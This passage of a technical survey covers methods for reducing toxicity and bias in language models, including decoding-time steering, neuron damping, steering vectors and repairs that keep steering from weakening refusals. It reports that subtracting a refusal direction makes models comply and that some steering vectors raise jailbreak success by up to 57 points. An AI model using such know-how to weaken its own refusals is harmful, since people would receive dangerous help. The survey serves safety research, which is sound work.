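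If $\Delta(w)$ is zero or positive, the word's probability changes only in the final rescaling. If it is negative, the method multiplies the probability by $e^{\lambda \Delta(w)}$, or by 0.01 if that is larger. A word whose probability rises from 10% to 15% after the description has $\Delta = -0.05$. Before rescaling, its probability drops to about 6% with $\lambda = 10$ and to 0.8% with $\lambda = 50$.

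Announcing that the text is *not* toxic could push the model towards the topic that the developer wants to avoid. Language models of that time handled negation badly, and people rarely say that a text isn't racist unless it has something to do with racism.

Self-debiasing can also reduce stereotypes, though less reliably. The CrowS-Pairs test uses pairs of sentences in which one is more stereotyped than the other. RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, rated the more stereotyped sentence as more likely in 65.5% of pairs. Self-debiasing lowered this to 58.8%, closer to the ideal of 50%, but the result got slightly worse for sexual orientation.

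### Adding an expert and subtracting an anti-expert

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic comments, the *expert*, and another on toxic comments, the *anti-expert*. At each step, all three models compute logits for the next token, and the program combines them:

$$\tilde z = z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)$$

Here $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert. The rule multiplies the base model's probability for each token by $(P^+/P^-)^\alpha$, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

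In an example with three possible tokens, the base model gives them logits of 2, 1 and 2, the expert 2, 1 and 0, and the anti-expert 1, 1 and 3. With $\alpha = 1$, the new logits are 3, 1 and −1. The probability of the third token, which has the anti-expert's highest logit, falls from about 42% to 1.6%.

| $\alpha$ | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 42.2% | 15.5% | 42.2% |
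| 0.5 | 73.6% | 16.4% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 95.2% | 4.7% | 0.03% |

The expert and the anti-expert give the second token the same logit, so nothing suggests that it is toxic. It still loses most of its probability at $\alpha = 2$, because the first token's probability rises. Strong steering therefore makes the output more predictable and amplifies every accidental difference between the two comment models. To limit the damage, Liu and colleagues keep only the base model's most likely tokens, which together make up 90% of the probability, before they add the experts' logits, so the experts can't bring back a word to which the base model gives a very low probability.

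The expert helps mainly because it was trained on the same kind of text as the anti-expert. Both models imitate online comments, so subtracting the anti-expert's scores from the expert's cancels much of that style and leaves the difference in toxicity. When Liu and colleagues used the base model as the expert, the method still reduced toxicity, but perplexity was much higher.

### Fluency at higher strengths

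Every method here has a setting for its strength, and raising it usually makes the text somewhat less fluent. Liu and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 1.0 to 2.2 and found a smooth trade-off between toxicity and perplexity. Schick and colleagues give figures for each strength, using 1,225 prompts that had led every unmodified model in an earlier study to write highly toxic text. The middle column is the average share of continuations with each of six undesirable attributes, such as threats or profanity, and perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text.

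| Self-debiasing strength | Undesirable continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Off | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| $\lambda = 10$ | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| $\lambda = 50$ | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| $\lambda = 100$ | 17.6% | 21.4 |

The first 10 points of improvement barely raise perplexity. Increasing $\lambda$ from 50 to 100 gains only about 3 more points and raises perplexity by 2.2. Readers may not notice this increase, though. Human raters judged 87.0% of the continuations at $\lambda = 100$ fluent, compared with 83.3% without self-debiasing.

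Serious damage can also leave perplexity almost unchanged. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) prove in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a filter that rejects drafts and tries again can't raise the loss per token by more than $-\ln(\varepsilon)/n$ if it accepts every text of $n$ tokens with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. Suppose a filter rejects 90% of texts that mention women. For texts of 100 tokens, the loss per token rises by at most 0.023 and perplexity by at most 2.3%, so a developer who looks only at perplexity would probably approve the filter.

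### RealToxicityPrompts and its measure

Most of these studies use the same test. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took 100,000 English sentences from web pages, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective API's toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half is the prompt. The model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective API scores each one. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all $N$ prompts:

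$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{k=1,\dots,25} s(y_{i,k})$$

where $s(y_{i,k})$ is the score of continuation $k$ for prompt $i$. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. If the highest scores for three prompts are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, expected maximum toxicity is 0.5 and toxicity probability is one third.

Gehman and colleagues tested five models, including the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On non-toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity ranged from 0.49 to 0.58, and toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.60. On toxic prompts, toxicity probability was at least 0.82.

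These numbers describe the worst of 25 continuations, so they are higher than they would be for a single continuation. GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.48. If all those prompts carried the same risk, a toxicity rate of 2.6% per continuation would produce this result. The prompts differ in risk, so the true rate is probably higher, but it could still be far below 48%.

The number of attempts also affects comparisons between methods. In the original study, further training on non-toxic web text lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.23, and a list of banned words lowered it to 0.43. PPLM's figure was lower still, at 0.17, but Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt for it because it is so slow. On the same assumption of equal risk, unmodified GPT-2's probability would drop to about 0.23 with 10 continuations.

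Liu and colleagues later used 25 continuations for every method, with a larger GPT-2 and only non-toxic prompts. PPLM had almost no effect in their test.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 Large, unchanged | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.094 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 25.39 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.094 |
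| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.276 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.248 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.186 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.334 |

DExperts reduced toxicity more than further training did, at about the same perplexity. The non-toxic expert without the base model or the anti-expert had a toxicity probability of 0.464, so most of the benefit comes from the contrast. Three minutes of fine-tuning on about 650 toxic comments was enough to lower expected maximum toxicity to about GeDi's level. The method therefore suits a developer who has an unusual definition of harmful language and few examples of it.

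### Automatic scores and human judgements

Perspective API was built for online comments, and it is less reliable on text from language models. When Gehman and colleagues compared its scores with their own judgements, the correlation was 0.83 for web documents and 0.65 for GPT-2's output. Cutting a continuation after 20 tokens can also leave a word fragment that looks like a swear word.

Perspective API labelled 69% of the original continuations as toxic, and 31% after self-debiasing at $\lambda = 100$. Human raters judged 39% and 19.7% of the same outputs to be toxic. The API overstated the absolute reduction, at 38 points instead of 19, but the relative reductions were similar, at 55% and 49%.

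Welbl and colleagues tested much stronger interventions on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Without them, the model's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.44. PPLM lowered this to 0.25, and strict filtering of the training data lowered it to 0.17. An output filter that chose among up to four drafts, a much simpler method than PPLM, lowered it to 0.05. Combining all three lowered it to 0.01.

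Human ratings of toxicity also fell, roughly in line with the automatic scores. After strong interventions, however, human raters found that most outputs with automatic scores still above 0.75 were not toxic. Of the outputs that scored above 0.5 after strict training-data filtering, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

Once steering has made toxic outputs rare, most flags are false alarms, as with filters that look for rare harmful requests. A developer who keeps lowering the toxicity score after that point mostly removes harmless text that mentions certain groups. In Welbl and colleagues' experiment, strict filtering of the training data made the model worse at predicting text about women and ethnic minorities, and affected dialects unequally.

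### Similar classifiers for steering and scoring

False alarms can make a steered model look worse than it is, while toxic outputs that both the steering and scoring classifiers miss can make it look better. Suppose a model writes 100 toxic outputs, and the steering classifier recognises 80 of them. The other 20 might be sarcastic insults without swear words. If steering removes everything the classifier recognises, those 20 remain. Scoring with the same classifier gives zero, so an 80% reduction looks like 100%. A scorer that independently misses a fifth of toxic texts would find 16 of the remaining 20. A scorer trained on comments similar to the steering classifier's would probably miss many of the same insults and find fewer.

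This problem could affect the early studies. PPLM, GeDi and DExperts all relied on comment collections that Jigsaw released for competitions to model toxicity, and Jigsaw also runs Perspective API. Welbl and colleagues used a separate classifier for their output filter so that the API would not both filter and score. However, they filtered the training data with the API itself, because it matched the automatic test most closely. Their figures for training-data filtering are therefore the most likely to be inflated.

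A developer can reduce the problem by scoring outputs with a classifier trained on different data and by having people rate a random sample. The sample has to include outputs with low scores, because those include the harmful outputs that both classifiers miss.

In Liu and colleagues' human comparison, raters judged the DExperts output less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than the reverse, whereas the automatically measured toxicity probability fell from 0.520 to 0.128. The human result doesn't show how much of the automatic improvement is real, because raters compared single continuations and most of GPT-2's are harmless anyway.

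### Decoding methods for current models

Current chat models rarely insult people unprovoked. They more often cause harm by politely helping with something dangerous, and an anti-expert trained on rude comments would probably not steer a model away from giving advice about fake expense reports. To suppress such advice, a developer would need an anti-expert that readily helps with crimes, which would be dangerous to keep on a server. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse this kind of method. With a negative $\alpha$, DExperts steers towards toxic text.

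Newer methods target harmful requests directly. Banerjee (2025), in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, presents SafeInfer, which adjusts the model's output to the context during generation. Its test set, HarmEval, has about 550 questions in 11 categories of forbidden content. The method's strength depends partly on a setting called $\gamma$, and the rates of successful attacks and needless refusals were both lowest at about $\gamma = 0.5$. This is better than the usual trade-off, in which reducing harmful answers increases needless refusals, but a developer would have to check whether the same value works for another model.

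In Si and colleagues' comparison, changes during decoding brought only modest gains, perhaps because models with safety training already produce fewer harmful outputs. Einbinder and colleagues' threshold and the gate on Apple's adapters are two ways to avoid interfering with answers that are already safe.

The added computation depends mostly on how large the helper models are compared with the base model. Two small experts of 124 million parameters each add about 32% to the arithmetic of GPT-2 Large. In practice they doubled the time per continuation, and the large experts multiplied it by 3.6. With a base model of 70 billion parameters, two experts of 1 billion each would add only about 3% to the arithmetic, though the delay could again be larger. For each token, GeDi needs two passes through its helper model. Self-debiasing needs at least one extra pass through the base model, so the share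 of computation it adds doesn't shrink as the base model grows.

All of these methods also need access that many customers don't have. PPLM requires the model's activations, and the others require next-token probabilities. Liu and colleagues could steer a small version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface because it returned the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens, which were enough to reduce toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111. Helper models must split text into the same tokens as the base model, so a developer who switches to a base model with a different vocabulary has to train new helpers.

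## Changing what happens inside the network

Decoding methods correct a model's scores after the model has computed them. A developer who has the weights can instead change the activations that produce those scores, without running a second language model. The developer can damp the neurons that respond most strongly to toxic text, or add a steering vector, which pushes the activations in a chosen direction.

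### Damping neurons that respond to toxic text

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, introduced AURA, a damping method that treats each neuron outside the attention steps as a toxicity classifier. They ran each model on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from a Jigsaw collection and recorded each neuron's highest response to any token in each comment. They then computed the AUC of these values to measure how well each neuron separates the two groups.

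AURA multiplies the response of neuron $m$ by a factor that depends only on this AUC:

$$\alpha_m = \begin{cases} 1 - 2\,(\text{AUC}_m - 0.5) & \text{if } \text{AUC}_m > 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a neuron's highest responses are 2.5 and 1.0 for two toxic comments, and 2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3 for five harmless ones. The toxic comment has the higher response in eight of the ten toxic–harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.8 and the factor is $1 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0.4$. This factor reduces a response of 3.0 to 1.2. A neuron with an AUC of 0.55 keeps 90% of its response, and one that separates the two groups perfectly contributes nothing.

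The developer can write this scaling into the weights. Before the nonlinear function, the neuron's response is $z_m = w_m \cdot x + b_m$, so multiplying the row $w_m$ and the constant $b_m$ by 0.4 gives the same result as multiplying the response by 0.4. The model then runs at its usual speed. As with a merged LoRA adapter, only someone who still has the factors can undo the change, and even they can't undo it where a factor is zero. In this form, AURA is a monolithic method, although its intervention is targeted.

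Damping neurons works better than switching them off because they still pass on some of the information the model needs for ordinary text. Suau and colleagues compared several versions on MPT-7B, which had a perplexity of 5.98 before any change.

| Change to MPT-7B | Toxicity divided by | Change in perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Switch off the best-chosen number of neurons | 1.1 | +0.06 |
| Switch off all neurons with an AUC above 0.5 | not reported | to over 1,000 |
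| Halve the response of the best-chosen number of neurons | 2.3 | +0.92 |
| AURA | 1.8 | +0.34 |

Halving the outputs of the right neurons reduced toxicity more than AURA did, but unlike AURA, it requires the developer to search for the best number of neurons and the best damping factor for each model. Damping randomly chosen neurons raised perplexity and hardly changed toxicity, which is good evidence that the AUC identifies neurons that matter for toxic text.

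AURA changes far more neurons than the few hundred in the DPO experiment, and most of them only slightly. Its result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that the most toxic neurons explain only a small part of what DPO does.

### AURA's results and their limits

The team tested AURA on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The last column is average accuracy on five tests of common sense and general knowledge.

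| Model | Toxicity score | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.382 → 0.289 | 29.07 → 28.11 | 38.9% → 38.9% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 → 0.180 | 9.00 → 9.52 | 50.4% → 48.0% |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 → 0.243 | 7.39 → 7.63 | 57.1% → 56.9% |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 → 0.187 | 5.98 → 6.32 | 47.9% → 46.6% |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 → 0.240 | 5.72 → 5.98 | 55.2% → 54.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 → 0.218 | 5.98 → 7.96 | 53.1% → 52.9% |
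| Mistral-7B | 0.380 → 0.173 | 6.24 → 6.96 | 57.2% → 57.2% |

On GPT-2 XL, AURA did better than DExperts, which lowered the toxicity score only to 0.321 and raised perplexity by 1.48. Suau and colleagues describe AURA's effect on perplexity as minimal. That is fair for most of these models but not for Llama 2, where perplexity rose by a third.

AURA was also not always the best choice. On Mistral-7B, switching off a well-chosen set of neurons lowered the score to 0.103, with a smaller rise in perplexity than AURA caused and almost the same accuracy. On Llama 2 it lowered the score to 0.131, though accuracy fell by about four points. Unlike the other models in the table, these two use a kind of feed-forward step called SwiGLU. Many later models use it too, so a developer with a current model should probably test both methods.

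The toxicity scores come from a public classifier that the team chose partly because its scores agreed with Perspective API's, so the two may miss the same insults. But human raters also preferred the treated models and found their continuations about half as toxic on average.

AURA can add to the effect of a system prompt. On an instruction-tuned version of Falcon-7B, prompts asking for polite text reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.28 on average, and adding AURA increased the reduction to a factor of 2.35. Prompts asking for toxic text raised toxicity by a factor of 1.58, and adding AURA halved that toxicity. AURA failed on some prompts that asked the model to be unethical or foolish. The Jigsaw comments contain insults and threats, but not necessarily examples of bad character, so developers can't use the AUC to find the neurons involved. Dampening neurons chosen with these comments would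 also probably not prevent polite advice about embezzlement.

### Looking for toxicity in other models

If toxic text depended on the same part of the network in every model, developers could reuse one edit for many models. Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, looked for such a part in five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. For each layer, they averaged the activations separately for toxic and neutral prompts, then added up the absolute differences between the two averages.

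The location of the differences varied by model. In Qwen2.5, the largest were in the early feed-forward blocks. In Phi-2, the early layers had large differences in both the attention and feed-forward blocks, while the later layers had them mainly in the feed-forward blocks. In Gemma 2, the differences in later layers were mainly in the attention blocks. A second measure, based on gradients, pointed to the first few layers of TinyLlama and to layers 19 to 23 of Llama 3.2. The Llama result doesn't fit the paper's abstract, which places toxicity mainly in early feed-forward layers. One weakness of summing the differences is that a block can score high just because all its activations are large.

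Beniwal and Singh then edited the weights of the selected layers. Let $\mu_T$ and $\mu_N$ be the average inputs to a weight matrix $W$ for toxic and neutral text, and let $\delta = \mu_T - \mu_N$. For a feed-forward block, their edit has the same effect as leaving $W$ alone and changing its input $h$ to

$$h - \alpha\,\frac{\mu_T \cdot h}{\lVert \mu_T \rVert^2}\,\delta$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha = 1$, the average toxic input becomes the average neutral input. A cap on the size of the edit can weaken this effect.

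An input at right angles to $\mu_T$ would stay the same. Neutral text probably isn't at right angles to $\mu_T$, contrary to what Beniwal and Singh expect, because the toxic and neutral averages share everything that the two kinds of sentences have in common. For example, if $\mu_T = (10, 2)$ and $\mu_N = (10, 0)$, the fraction in the formula is $100/104 = 0.96$ for the average neutral input, so harmless text gets almost the full correction. This may be why strong edits did so much damage. The table shows five of the team's feed-forward edits. Two guard models, PolyGuard and Llama Guard, judged the answers.

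| Model | Layers edited | Strength | Flagged by PolyGuard | Flagged by Llama Guard | Perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 2 | 28.2% → 24.8% | 0.4% → 0% | 29.9 → 30.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 5 | 37.8% → 32.2% | 2.2% → 1.0% | 22.2 → 24.8 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 10 | 2 | 44.6% → 29.8% | 4.4% → 3.0% | 17.6 → 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10 | 5 | 44.8% → 38.2% | 2.6% → 2.6% | 18.2 → 35.8 |
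| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 20 | 39.8% → 0% | 2.2% → 0% | 22.2 → 9,297 |

In the last row, both guards flagged nothing as unsafe because the model's output was gibberish. The same settings raised Gemma's perplexity from 29.9 to 1,745 and increased the share of its answers that PolyGuard flagged by 21 percentage points. Beniwal and Singh recommend editing only three to five layers, with a strength of 1 to 5.

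Beniwal and Singh also compared editing the feed-forward blocks with editing only the attention blocks. The feed-forward edits lowered the share of answers flagged by PolyGuard by 6.4 points in TinyLlama and 5.6 points in Llama 3.2. The attention edits raised that share by 4.6 and 3.6 points, but Llama Guard rated them as an improvement. Beniwal and Singh suggest that the attention edits make the model refuse more often and that PolyGuard penalizes refusals, but no human checked the answers.

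Some of these differences may be due to chance. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests about 500 answers per test. If so, the "elimination" of toxicity in Gemma is a change from two flagged answers to none. Differences of three or four points can easily arise by chance in a sample of this size, and the unedited Llama model scored 37.8% in one run and 39.8% in another. The 14.8-point drop in TinyLlama is too large to be due to chance.

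The team also tried a removable version, which scales down the output of whole layers while the model runs. In tests on Llama 3.2 with toxic and neutral versions of the same sentences, strong scaling of the feed-forward blocks raised perplexity from 13.0 to 135.4. Halving the strength raised it much less, from 13.0 to 21.9. Adaptive scaling damps layers according to how concentrated the differences are. Beniwal and Singh's table shows that it raised perplexity from 13.6 to 139.3, although they write that it avoids this problem.

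### Building a steering vector

Contrastive activation addition, a widely used way to build a steering vector, starts with multiple-choice questions that have one answer with the desired behaviour and one without it. For refusals, a question could be how to respond to "How can I embezzle money?", with a refusal as answer A and the fake expense reports as answer B. The developer runs the model on the question twice, once followed by each letter, and records the activations at that letter. The vector for layer $\ell$ is the average difference over all $n$ questions:

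$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h_\ell(p_i, y_i^+) - h_\ell(p_i, y_i^-)\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is a question, and $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ are the letters of the answers with and without the behaviour. The question is the same in both runs, so most of what it contributes to the activations cancels out. The desired answer should be A in about half of the questions, because otherwise the vector also contains the difference between the letters.

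Suppose a layer has only two activations. For one question they are (3, 1) with the desired answer and (1, 2) with the other answer, a difference of (2, −1). For a second question the difference is (1, 2). The vector is the average of the two differences, (1.5, 0.5). Adding it with a strength of 2 changes activations of (4, 3) to (7, 4).

The developer then has to choose a layer. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tried every layer with strengths of −1, 0 and 1 on harmless prompts and kept those where steering had a strong effect. At a good layer, steering also works in both directions, so a negative strength suppresses the behaviour. In later experiments by two members of the team, the best layers were layer 13 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 30 in Qwen2.5-14B, so a developer has to repeat the search for each model.

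The same strength can have a different effect in different models. Adding a vector of length 5 is a modest change if typical activations have a length of 50, but a drastic one if they have a length of 8. The developer therefore tries several strengths and measures the desired behaviour, ordinary performance and refusals at each one. Even a well-chosen strength affects some prompts more than others.

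### Steering only when a condition is met

*Conditional steering* gives the vector a gate, like the one on Apple's adapters. It adds the vector only if a score $s(x)$ for the prompt $x$ is above a threshold $c$:

$$h' = h + \lambda(x)\,v, \qquad \lambda(x) = \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if } s(x) > c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The score can come from a probe or from a second vector. To build the second vector, the developer can subtract the average activations on ordinary prompts from those on prompts about crime, for example. The score is then the *cosine similarity* between this vector and the activations of the new prompt:

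$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 0.96. If the condition uses an earlier layer than the steering does, the model can apply the steering vector without processing the prompt again.

In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, and a classifier catches 80 of those but wrongly flags 495 harmless ones. Ordinary steering changes the activations for all 10,000 prompts. Conditional steering changes them only for the 575 flagged prompts, so the other 9,405 harmless prompts get exactly the base model's answers. But the 20 harmful prompts that the classifier misses get no steering.

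Some steering vectors, such as one that makes a chatbot more open to correction, have to act on most prompts. A developer could reverse the condition and switch the steering off when a prompt looks dangerous, so that it doesn't interfere with the model's own safety training. This would help against plainly worded requests. Jailbreaks are harder to handle because many disguise the request, which may also keep the condition from triggering.

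Suau and colleagues suspect that applying AURA only when needed would preserve more of the model's original abilities, but they didn't test this. The steering experiments described below applied the vector to every prompt, so they don't show how much applying it selectively would help either.

### Steering can change how often a model refuses

Li and colleagues tested vectors for behaviours that seem to have little to do with refusing requests, such as openness, flattery and talking about oneself as an AI. They applied these vectors to six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and gave the models harmful requests from JailbreakBench, both as written and with simple attack wording around them.

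Steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points for requests as written, but often by more than 30 points with attack wording. The largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50. A vector's effect was hard to predict from the name of its behaviour. Perhaps unsurprisingly, a vector for flattery made models more compliant, but a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered the attack success rate.

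To look for an explanation, the team computed a *refusal direction* $r$ for each model, using Arditi and colleagues' 2024 method. This direction is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Adding it makes the model refuse, and subtracting it makes the model comply. Vectors pointing partly along $r$ lowered the attack success rate, and vectors pointing partly against it raised the rate. In five of the six models, cosine similarity with $r$ explained at least 85% of the differences between vectors under one type of attack. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 0.1 increase in cosine similarity went with a drop of about 12.5 points in attack success per unit of strength. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no such relationship.

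The vectors also affect responses to harmless requests. In the Qwen models, the vector against LGBTQ rights made needless refusals much more common, and the vector for self-awareness made them less common. A developer who tests only harmful requests could mistake the increase in refusals for a safety improvement.

Testing only plainly worded requests is also risky. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) reports follow-up experiments in which steering Qwen2.5-14B at a strength of 1.5 raised the attack success rate by 5.2 points for plain requests, but by 47.7 points for one type of automated attack. The developer of a steering vector therefore has to test refusals on harmful requests with and without an attack, on ordinary requests, and on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

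### Removing the part that weakens refusals

If the trouble comes from the overlap with the refusal direction, the obvious repair is to remove that overlap from the steering vector. When $r$ has length 1, the repaired vector is

$$v^{\perp} = v - (v \cdot r)\,r$$

For $v = (3, -1)$ and $r = (0, 1)$, the result is $(3, 0)$. The vector no longer has a component pointing away from refusal at this layer, and the rest of it stays the same.

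Li and colleagues found that this helped only a little. In the five larger models, it made the changes in attack success about 15% to 25% smaller on average. So the overlap with $r$ predicts the side effect well but causes only a small part of it. They suggest two reasons. Refusals may depend on several directions, so removing one leaves the others. Later layers may also turn what remains of the vector into activations that again point against refusals.

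Li and Kasneci use an optimiser to find which direction to remove from a steering vector. Their method, CAST (Constrained Ablation for Safe STeering), starts with a random direction, removes it from the vector and rescales the result to the vector's original length. It then adjusts the direction to make refusals of harmful prompts more likely, within two limits. The steered model's answers to prompts about the target behaviour must stay close to those it gives with the original vector, and refusals of harmless prompts must not become more likely than in the unsteered model. During training, the weight on each limit increases while the model violates it and decreases while the model satisfies it.

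To measure refusals, they compare the probabilities of a small set of tokens $R$ that are common in refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry":

$$D_R = \sum_{s \in R} p(s)\,\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

Here $p$ comes from the unsteered model and $q$ from the steered one. They average this over the first four tokens of the answer. Suppose "cannot" is the only token in $R$ and has a probability of 60% without steering. $D_R$ is 0.42 if steering lowers this probability to 30%, and −0.09 if the repaired vector raises it to 70%. The optimisation favours negative values over zero, so the repair can make the model refuse more often than it did before any steering.

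The table shows attack success rates at a strength of 1 for three behaviours: accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness. The averages include plain requests and six types of attack, three of which were absent from training. The worst case is the combination of behaviour and attack with the highest rate.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B, mean (worst) | Qwen2.5-14B, mean (worst) | Llama 3.1 8B, mean (worst) |
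|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| CAST | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

The repaired vectors also kept most of their intended effect, averaging 105% of the original in Qwen2.5-7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen2.5-14B. However, they lost about a quarter of their effect when used to increase a behaviour in Qwen2.5-14B.

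After the repair, Llama was still slightly less safe than without steering, and at higher strengths one type of attack still succeeded 4.6 points more often. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the repaired vectors caused up to 4.2 points more refusals than the original ones. Part of that increase only reverses an effect of the original vectors, which had made Llama refuse fewer of these prompts than it did without steering. Compared with the unsteered model, the largest increase was 3.2 points. The repair hardly changed refusals on ordinary instructions.

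The limit on needless refusals was essential. Without it, the repaired vector for accepting correction raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless prompts by 13.2 percentage points. Without either limit, the rate rose by 50.4 points, and attack success fell slightly below its level without steering, but only because the model refused so much. Removing more than one direction didn't help much. With two directions removed, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded a little less often, but the power-seeking vector lost more than half of its effect.

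Each vector needs its own repair, which took about 90 minutes on one A100 processor for the two smaller models. The directions CAST removed for different behaviours were related but not the same, with cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84. A developer with one or two vectors can repair them with little compute, and a repaired vector is as easy to switch off as the original.

### Replacing the layer that receives the vector

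A different repair changes the network around the vector. In an ordinary feed-forward block, one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, so a vector meant for one behaviour also disturbs others. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, replace the block at the steering layer with a *transcoder*, which imitates the block but spreads its computation over many more units, few of which are active at once:

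$$z = \phi(Ex + a), \qquad y = Dz + b$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the input and output of the block, $z$ lists the values of the units, and $\phi$ keeps only the strongest of these values. Training sets the matrices $E$ and $D$ and the vectors $a$ and $b$. The transcoders have 65,536 units in the two Gemma 3 models and 131,072 in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering changes 256 of these units, chosen beforehand because they respond differently to answers with and without the target behaviour.

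The team trains the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector, while the rest of the model stays frozen. The training has three aims:

- With steering on, the model should show more of the target behaviour.
- With steering on, its answers to harmful requests should match those of the original model.
- With steering off, all its answers should match those of the original model.

After training, the team discards the temporary vector, freezes the transcoder and builds a new vector by any ordinary method. This last step needs no safety data of its own, because the transcoder has already learned to limit the side effects.

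Yu and colleagues used willingness to accept correction as the target behaviour. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to requests from three datasets that the team had not used in training. CAA is contrastive activation addition, and SSV is a vector optimised only for the target behaviour.

| Version | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model, no steering | 11.4% | 17.2% | 10.9% |
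| Original model with CAA | 45.9% | 25.8% | 32.8% |
| Transcoder with CAA | 14.5% | 14.4% | 12.3% |
| Original model with SSV | 42.5% | 20.4% | 35.0% |
| Transcoder with SSV | 14.4% | 15.4% | 12.9% |

The replacement removed most of the increase in the Gemma models, though their rate of harmful answers was still 1 to 3 points higher than without steering. In Llama, the rate fell below its original level. A third kind of vector, OPIUM, already includes a safety aim. The transcoder improved its results in both Gemma models, but in Llama the improvement was under one point and could be due to chance.

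Some of the protection may come from weaker steering. Before steering, the original Gemma 3 4B gave the correctable answer an average probability of 77.1%, and CAA raised this to 80.3%. With the transcoder, the probability was already 78.5% before steering, and CAA added only one more point. In the other two models, CAA also added less on the transcoder than on the original block. The final probabilities were similar or higher, so this may not matter to someone who wants only the target behaviour. But it makes the side effects harder to compare, since weaker steering would probably disturb refusals less anyway.

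Yu and colleagues tested only one target behaviour and measured it with multiple-choice questions instead of free conversation. Their main results also leave out needless refusals, which Li and Kasneci found to result from careless optimisation. Ranking the two repairs would be premature. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 17.2% of the requests in one study and 1.5% in the other, so the tests and the standards for a harmful answer must differ a great deal.

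CAST does not change the base model's weights, so setting the strength to zero restores the original behaviour exactly. With a transcoder, setting the strength to zero restores it only approximately, as the shift from 77.1% to 78.5% in Gemma shows. To recover the base model exactly, the developer also has to put back the original feed-forward block.

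## Attaching and combining bias-reduction modules

Social bias is a difference in how a model treats groups, so a module that reduces it needs training data that distinguish the groups. Some modules learn from sentences in which a program has replaced words for one group with words for another. Others learn from labels for a person's gender, age or dialect. Developers can store either kind separately from the base model, so they could keep one module for each bias and combine them as needed.

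### Swapping words to balance the training text

Suppose a collection of text contains "He is a doctor" 80 times and "She is a doctor" 20 times. A model filling the gap in "___ is a doctor" does best by giving "He" a probability of 80% and "She" 20%. *Counterfactual data augmentation* adds a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped. Both versions now occur 100 times, so the best prediction is 50% for each.

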